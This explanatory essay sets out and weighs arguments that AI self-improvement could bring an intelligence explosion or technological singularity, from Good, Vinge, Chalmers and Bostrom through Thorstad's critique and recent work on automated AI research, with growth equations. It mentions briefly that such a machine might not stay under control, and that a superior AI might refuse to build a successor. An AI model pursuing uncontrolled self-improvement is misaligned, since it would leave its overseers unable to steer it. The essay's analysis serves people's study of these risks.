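# Arguments that AI will bring a technological singularity, and what it would mean for the people most exposed to AI

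## What a technological singularity would be, and who is most exposed to AI

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technological change becomes so fast that people can no longer predict or steer it. Most versions of the idea depend on artificial intelligence. If AI systems become good at designing AI systems, each one could help build a better one, until human researchers can no longer keep up. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann had applied it to technology by the 1950s, when a colleague recalled a conversation with him about ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. For decades the subject was confined to science fiction and a few computer scientists. It is now relevant to the plans of the frontier companies, which build the most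 capable AI models and include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

### What people mean by the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, complained in a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that people were using the name "singularity" for several different ideas. He divided these ideas into three schools of thought.

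The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so each century brings more change than the last. The strong version of this view is that progress also follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which a careful forecaster can use to predict when a new technology will arrive. Neither version requires machines to take over the inventing.

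The event-horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer sees nothing. It comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, by one of four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between person and computer, or biological improvement of the brain. He supported his argument with a comparison to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can run through "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did the same at much higher speed would be as different from humans as humans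 are from animals, and at that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended at an "opaque wall across the future".

Von Neumann seems to have thought of the singularity as ordinary progress happening very fast, while Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as its essence. Vinge's paper also describes how the singularity might fail to happen. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, the hardware would stop improving and no runaway would follow. Much of today's argument is still about whether design work can be automated.

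The strong form of the horizon claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, just as nobody can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at its level. But failing to predict specific actions does not rule out predicting other things. A weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still say with some confidence who will win. Similarly, someone who has no idea what a superhuman system would invent might still estimate how much electricity its data centres would need.

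The third school expects an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. People now usually call such AI superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. In the strong version of this view, which Yudkowsky held, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the AI keeps getting more intelligent until it reaches physical limits.

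The modest versions of these views support one another, but the strong ones conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is predicting what lies beyond the horizon and assuming that smarter-than-human machines wouldn't change the curve. Confusing these views still leads to mistakes. When some measure of AI ability doubles at regular intervals, that is evidence for accelerating change, whereas in an intelligence explosion the doublings would come sooner and sooner.

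"Singularity" also has a mathematical meaning: a date at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity. Suppose that every AI system is twice as capable as the one before. If each takes a year to build, capability doubles every year but is never infinite. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, capability doubles infinitely many times within two years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Such a date in a model is a sign that something the model leaves out must intervene first. A technological singularity doesn't require infinite growth, because people could lose control of events while every quantity stayed finite.

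### How a company builds and improves a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, explains that developers feed the network very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Improving the next model takes roughly five steps, and AI now has some part in all of them.

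Improving an AI model starts with ideas, such as a different network design, cleaner data or a cheaper way to train, and people still do most of this work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its staff set the research priorities and that high-level planning was a minimal share of what its AI agents wrote (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision). For *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic tested its Claude models on smaller choices of direction. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked various models to suggest the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude model. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

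Researchers then test the ideas in experiments, mostly on a small scale because a full-size trial is expensive. Agents are strongest at this step. Anthropic regularly gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code had, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by nearly as much.

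The ideas that survive go into a large training run. Such runs can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers, increasingly joined by AI agents, watch the run for crashes and for bad behaviour in the model. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude traced the problem to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days.

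Further training, called post-training, makes the raw network useful. In mathematics and programming, the model attempts a problem many times, software checks the attempts, and training reinforces what worked, so the model produces much of its own training material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from size alone.

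The last stage is deployment, when the company runs the finished model for customers and its own staff. The process then becomes a loop, because staff can use the model to help build its successor. Chan and colleagues point out that a better model can be used this way almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase.

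All of this uses compute, or computing power. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs a finished model, either for customers or for the company's own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. Inference now uses a growing share, and OpenAI has said that the portion of its research compute that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

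AI progress can come from using more compute or from using it better. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, takes one 700th of the compute it took that year, an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for the basic training of newer models are around threefold a year, and one estimate that covers every stage of development reaches tenfold. This wide range suggests that algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure.

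A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites figures from METR, an independent evaluator, that put the horizon on software tasks at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours because it was running out of long enough tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of 12-hour tasks, which would be a serious defect in most jobs.

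### From AI that helps with research to an intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the most loosely used term in the debate. Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, require that the system improve its capacity to improve, and find that no deployed system convincingly does so. Ord includes everything from AI that does a small part of the work to AI that does all of it, and gains that die out as well as gains that accelerate explosively. Ord's broad definition is more useful because it leaves speed and degree of automation as separate questions. Under this definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, since AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next improvement.

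It can happen without full automation of AI research. In August 2026, agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers a year earlier. They mostly expected gradual progress from tools that speed researchers up, to agents that handle parts of a project, and then to systems that run the whole research cycle. On the August 2026 figures, OpenAI was somewhere in the middle of this progression.

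It also does not have to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone speeds up AI progress, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Imagine a company where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and where good ideas get harder to find, so that software efficiency doubles only once for every two doublings of cumulative research effort. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four. Progress slows down even though every system helps to build a better one. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the real feedback loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

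Even a self-sustaining acceleration can stop short of an explosion. For example, AI might get very good at rewriting kernels, the low-level code that does the arithmetic on a chip. Faster kernels would let a company run more AI, which would rewrite kernels faster still. But if the chips already work at half their theoretical speed, better kernels can at most double it. At the ordinary rate of progress, which is threefold a year, a doubling takes less than eight months. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely.

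Researchers define an intelligence explosion in different ways. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that packs years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities become infinite in finite time, as in the mathematical singularity, which is a much more demanding condition. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that it meant AI building better AI ever faster, leading to exponential growth and eventually no need for people. Exponential growth cannot distinguish an explosion from current progress, since time horizons have been doubling at fairly regular intervals for years. Chan and colleagues' definition is the most practical because an observer could check it and it does not require anything to become infinite.

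Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes intelligence explosions by what AI has to improve. In a software intelligence explosion, AI only has to improve algorithms, data and code, using existing chips. The second type also requires AI to design better chips, and the third requires it to improve the factories as well. The software version could start soonest, because training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

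Self-improvement could occur without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could occur without a singularity. Zhang and colleagues connect the three as mechanism, process and end state, but the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that gains over a few generations of self-improving systems do not show that the gains will compound.

### The most exposed people

AI exposure is how much of a person's work AI can do or already does. "The extreme tail" of exposure has no settled definition. Economists usually score jobs. For instance, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It puts about 42% of jobs in that category, which is too many to be an extreme tail. Scoring jobs also doesn't distinguish someone who directs AI agents all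 day from a colleague with the same title who never uses them. It makes more sense to identify three groups of people: those who build frontier systems, those who use AI most heavily, and those whose tasks AI is closest to being able to do.

Hanne, an imagined engineer at a frontier company, is one of the builders. She used to write code for training runs, but now she directs a handful of agents that write it, reads their reports, and decides which experiments get chips. She would not stand out at OpenAI, where by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

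Dele, also imagined, runs a business that sells scheduling software to clinics, with a staff of three and a set of AI agents that work through the night. He is one of the power users described in Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), who keep agents running around the clock and trade tips on what else to automate. Dele gets a great deal out of his monthly AI subscription but has no say in what the next model can do or what it costs. When Vinge proposed amplifying human intelligence by computer as another path to the singularity, a reviewer objected that it would create "a rather sinister elite". If the reviewer was right, Dele is now part of that elite.

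Ruth, the last of the three, is two years into a career writing product descriptions and newsletters for shops. AI can produce nearly everything her clients pay her for. She is exposed even if she never uses a chatbot, because her clients can use one instead of hiring her.

Exposure alone does not determine which of them gain or lose, and the groups overlap. Hanne uses more AI than Dele does, and her job may also be among the first to be automated. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work because it is almost entirely digital, success is often easy to measure, and nobody has better data on how it is done than the companies themselves.

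## The argument that machines would design ever better machines

The best-known version of the argument takes up only a few sentences of a longer article. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, also put forward a theory of how brains store memory and meaning, because he thought engineers would have to understand more about the brain or about human thought before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. His reasoning about what would happen once they had built one runs as follows:

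1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make.

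Good's last line applies only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but many later writers leave it out. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it, because it is about what would follow if the machine existed.

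The third line nearly follows from the first two. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines, but it might still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) closes this gap in *The Singularity*. He argues that if people built the machine, and it can improve on the best that people can build, then it can improve on itself.

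Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow has a much larger gap. An explosion requires improvements that stay large and arrive quickly, and Good gives no reason in his few sentences to expect either. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

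### How far improvement could go

Chalmers split the argument into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

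- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long. Each step of his argument is qualified with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable. His conclusion is therefore mainly about how capable AI will become, rather than how quickly. It would still be correct if superintelligence arrived forty years after AI+, with no period in which years of progress happened in months.

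Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Current models beat human experts at some research tasks but fail at others that experienced people can complete, so it is hard to say whether the premise has already come true.

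Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods of creating intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers noted, doing it better does not produce cleverer babies. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer either. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, which is how they have produced successive generations of models.

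Chalmers identified the assumption behind the amplification premise, which is Good's step from better machines to an explosion. He called this assumption the proportionality thesis: any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself. These gains compound, so 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

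A weaker thesis than this would still support the argument. It only has to hold for one kind of system we can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It doesn't have to be about intelligence, which some researchers doubt is a single measurable thing. It could be about any ability, as long as having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability. Chalmers suggested programming. If better programmers write programs that are even better at programming, programming ability grows explosively, along with any other abilities that accompany it.

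Chalmers then considered how the argument could fail. Human intelligence might be near an upper limit, though he thought this unlikely because it would be odd for evolution to have just reached one. People might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Returns might diminish, as in the series that stops at 21%, and he considered this the most serious of the structural obstacles. Or the ability that grows explosively might not bring with it any abilities people care about, so that machines become superb at writing programs without helping with science or peace.

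Besides these obstacles, Chalmers describes two kinds of defeaters. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or accident that stops technological progress, or a shortage of energy, money or other resources. Motivational defeaters are a lack of will. Most people might not want to create AI+, governments might prevent it by law or force, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was not in its interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely of all to stop an explosion. But when he raised them with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the government would not block AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

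### How speed depends on effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom dealt with speed more directly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divided the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, by the difficulty of improving it. He called the effort optimisation power (O) and the difficulty recalcitrance (R), which is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence (I). The rate of improvement is then:

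dI/dt = O / R

If people supply constant effort and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) is constant too, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Once the system does its own design work, effort grows as intelligence grows. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, but exponential growth can be quite slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

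To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. Dividing I by 1/I gives dI/dt = I². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, which leads to a mathematical singularity. In his worked example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom drew on the history of computing to justify letting recalcitrance fall. Suppose that the capacity of computing systems had been doubling every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances, while the effort behind this stayed about the same. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last, so constant effort would have been producing larger and larger additions, which is what Bostrom means by falling recalcitrance.

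He also described ways improvement could suddenly become easy. Once engineers had simulated one brain, they could quickly simplify the simulation or copy other brains. A system could read the whole Library of Congress, or move to more and faster hardware. A single software insight might be all that was missing, or a system's general reasoning might become good enough for it to work on its own design. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the book, participants objected that developers would have used up most of the easy gains on the way to human level. They asked why a system that can read extremely fast would not already have read most of the internet. They have proved right about reading, since developers trained today's models on internet text long before the models could do research.

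### Whether the growth would last

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough philosophical reply. Thorstad takes the hypothesis to be that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may get close to the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt the accelerating growth.

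He argues that the claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that nothing rules it out is not enough. Periods of very fast growth usually end. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Good ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easier ideas would already have been found.

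Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If Hanne, the engineer from the previous section, had agents that did nine-tenths of a project instantly, she would still have to do the other tenth herself, so the project would go at most ten times as fast. He also points to physical constraints. When he wrote, the best transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory cost billions of dollars.

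The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

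Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts an explosion has to show why growth would continue despite these obstacles, and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to. The obstacles don't make an explosion impossible, and he doesn't say they do. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was that the computing pioneer Alan Turing differed only a little from an average person in design ability, but he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

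Thorstad agrees with Bostrom that simulated brains, more reading and more hardware could plausibly improve AI, but sees no reason to think the improvements would be big enough or last long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a missing insight might be found, or that general reasoning might suddenly become useful. Thorstad argues that these suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Bostrom is wrong, too, that research effort stayed constant under Moore's law. The effort needed for each doubling of chip density rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

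These criticisms succeed against the arguments as Chalmers and Bostrom wrote them. There are good replies, though, and each of them rescues something.

The point about Moore's law is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, whereas the eighteen-fold rise is in effort per doubling. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. The last doubling added half of the final total, or about 1.5 million times as many transistors as the first, but took only 18 times as much effort. Effort per transistor therefore fell enormously. If transistors are the unit, recalcitrance fell nearly as steeply as Bostrom assumed, so his premise that it falls still holds, but only for hardware.

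For intelligence, the answer depends on the scale used to measure it. If every doubling of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, then the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteen-fold, and Thorstad is right. Chalmers had already noted that for almost any measure of intelligence that makes his argument work, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, that makes it fail. Thorstad's evidence from chess has the same problem. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A better measure here is how much research a system can do, because that research helps build the next system.

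Diminishing returns don't necessarily defeat Chalmers's amplification premise. Ideas do get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, but an automated research programme can use its discoveries to add more AI researchers. If their number grows fast enough, the rate of discovery rises even as each new idea takes more work to find. Whether their number does grow fast enough is an empirical question that reasoning alone can't settle.

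Physical limits also weaken the argument less than Thorstad suggests. They ensure that growth stops at some point, but it would have to stop before superintelligence to defeat the amplification premise, and even sooner to prevent years of progress from happening in months. Thorstad makes the argument easier to refute by requiring growth through many orders of magnitude.

His objection that the machines in the Turing example may have had no ability to design anything is now outdated, because today's models write most of the code at the companies that build them. This supports the extension premise and the first step of the amplification premise, but it can't show that the gains will stay proportionate, since gains so far are weak evidence about later ones. None of these replies addresses bottlenecks.

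### A workforce instead of a brilliant machine

The current form of the argument does not involve an ultraintelligent machine. Chan and colleagues published it on 28 September 2026. The co-authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All four wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

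They argue that as AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they add to the workforce doing that research. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. This argument requires AI only to match current researchers at AI research, not to surpass every person at everything as Good's argument did, because software can be copied and the copies can work around the clock.

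OpenAI's inference compute can generate around 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

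This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, and they could cost a good deal more. It also doesn't account for computing resources, since twenty million automated researchers at one company would have to share the chips on which a few thousand people now run their experiments. But the point doesn't depend on an exact comparison. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, and the obvious answer is that AI progress would slow a great deal.

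This kind of feedback already exists, since engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. But a faster chip speeds up only some of the steps in designing the next one, and people still do the rest. If AI did all the research, every improvement in software would speed up the whole process. At the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

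Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against this:

- **Diminishing returns.** Each further advance takes more research than the last, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or be unable to divide it up. Estimates from past AI research suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to overcome this, but they rest on limited data.
- **Limits on compute and data.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and models need material to learn from. The evidence on compute is mixed. Data is less of a problem in programming and mathematics, where software can check a model's attempts, than in biology, where somebody may have to run a slow and expensive experiment.
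- **Hard-to-automate tasks.** If people still have to do some essential part of the work, they set the pace. Theoretical models suggest that fast enough automation elsewhere could outweigh this, but nobody has good data on which tasks will hold out.
- **Slow processes.** A training run of three months takes three months however many researchers are waiting for it. Developers might get round this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and it is unclear how far that can go.

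These frictions are measurable versions of Thorstad's objections. He argued that ideas get harder to find, that one bottleneck is enough to slow everything down, and that resources run out. Chan and colleagues agree that all of this happens and ask how large the effects are. They also claim much less than Good did. They think there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence. In their view, AI tools do not yet boost research enough to start one, but newer systems are probably getting close. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and consider full automation in that time a serious possibility.

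The equations used to model this process leave a lot open, including how large the acceleration would be and how long it would last. There is no agreed way to weigh software that does the same work more cheaply against software that does something new, and only the first kind translates directly into more researchers. A vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. That could help the argument if better models are worth far more than many copies of weaker ones, or hurt it if companies only get more copies of something mediocre. The equations come from economics, where they have described growth of a few per cent a year well, but they may not work for growth many times faster. Taken literally, they also predict a mathematical singularity.

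Sceptics can still cite El Louadi (November 2025), who wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's article. He wrote that experiments had made modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off, and that people had come up with every major new design since 2023. He added that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. That comparison proves little, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models get close to it.

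His main point describes the record fairly, but it is weak evidence about the future. The argument concerns what would happen if AI did most AI research, and for nearly all of those sixty years AI did almost none of it. The condition Good wrote about is only now starting to be met. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

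### The premises that turn on evidence

Good's first three lines need hardly any evidence. The rest of the argument, in its current form, depends on premises that could turn out to be false:

1. **AI can do all, or nearly all, of AI research.** What matters is which tasks still need a person, and whether those tasks hold up everything else. Choosing what to work on is an obvious candidate.
2. **Each improvement adds enough research effort to pay for the next one.** This is the surviving form of the proportionality thesis. On a fixed stock of chips, the returns to research effort have to be above 1 and stay there for a while.
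3. **Compute and data don't run out first.** Automated researchers must be able to learn from small, cheap experiments what will work in a full-size model.
4. **The loop can go round quickly.** If every generation has to wait for a long training run, the gain per generation has to be correspondingly large.
5. **Skill at AI research goes along with other skills.** Otherwise companies will end up with systems that are extraordinarily good at making AI and not much use for anything else.
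6. **Nobody stops it.** This depends on what companies and governments decide to do, and no measurement of AI systems can settle it.

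## How fast self-improvement could run

In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence reaches infinity at 18 months because he set the rate of improvement equal to the square of intelligence. With other formulas, the same loop produces steady or slowing growth. In the August 2026 paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, Ord works out, mostly with school mathematics, which conditions lead to infinity and which lead only to very fast growth.

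### Powers and doublings

Let A stand for how capable an AI system is at AI research. Most models start from this equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which ability rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the power p sets how strongly current ability affects that rate. If p is 0, there is no such effect, so ability rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, it improves four times as fast.

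Each doubling of A has to add twice as much ability as the one before, but the system is improving 2^p times as fast, so the doubling takes 2/2^p times as long. When p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, A becomes infinite after two years, which is the mathematical singularity from the first section.

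Any power above 1 has the same result, because times that shrink by a constant fraction always add up to something finite. But the date can be a long way off:

| Power p | Each doubling compared with the one before | Date of infinity, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | never |
| 1 | the same length | never |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | about year 145 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | about year 15 |
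| 2 | half as long | year 2 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that a power as low as 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that lowering the power toward 1 delays the singularity, which disappears only when the power reaches 1.

An earlier model by Moravec gives a reason to take a power of 2 seriously. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that each addition to knowledge about computing multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If a constant number of people add to this knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, computers that are twice as fast add knowledge twice as fast, and each addition increases speed by twice as much, so speed rises four times as fast. Moravec thought his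 assumption was too optimistic, since new ideas often make older ones obsolete. He tried several weaker versions, and speed still reached infinity unless it rose only in proportion to knowledge.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With powers of A, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this gap comes from the choice of formula. Consider instead:

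dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to log A, so it rises as A rises, and growth is faster than exponential. But log A rises by only a fixed amount each time A doubles, so after n doublings the growth rate is proportional to n. Successive doublings take roughly 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on.

These times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. A third plus a quarter is more than a half, the next four terms also add up to more than a half, so do the next eight, and so on. So A eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite.

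This is still extremely fast growth, because the number of doublings grows exponentially. If that number doubles every year, a system that starts at 2 reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than 4 billion after five. Mathematicians call this double exponential growth.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil preferred to model growth as a double exponential. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. He also thought a double exponential fitted the record, since computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by the time he wrote.

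Kurzweil explained this by a network effect. If each of n users gets a benefit proportional to log n, the whole network is worth n log n. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet system for connecting computers, had put the value at n². Kurzweil thought this was too high, because the internet does not become twice as useful to one person when it doubles in size. When the formulas are used to model how knowledge feeds its own growth, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date under Metcalfe's formula but not under Kurzweil's. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in Kurzweil's formula is enough to make knowledge infinite at a finite date again.

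Ord suggests that the A log A form could arise in AI research if A is the number of automated researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. That is plausible, but so is duplicated effort, which would lower the growth rate. The range of formulas between those that give exponential growth and those that reach infinity in finite time is narrow. Ord would treat it as an interesting footnote if AI systems improved continuously, but they don't.

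### Why the length of each loop matters

The equations so far assume that every gain, however small, feeds back immediately, but real feedback takes time. Sound from a speaker takes about a tenth of a second to reach a microphone 30 metres away, so when the microphone feeds that speaker, the volume climbs in steps. People hear a smooth howl because the steps are so short.

In AI self-improvement, the generation time is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. It depends on what is being improved. An agent may need only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that prompts a model and connects it to tools. Developing better methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can take months, and replacing the machines that print the finest circuits on chips could take decades.

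The result changes if improvement comes in steps rather than continuously. With a power of 2 again, k equal to 1 and A starting at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If each loop instead takes a year and adds A² to A, A has only reached 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of loops can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever loops have a minimum length.

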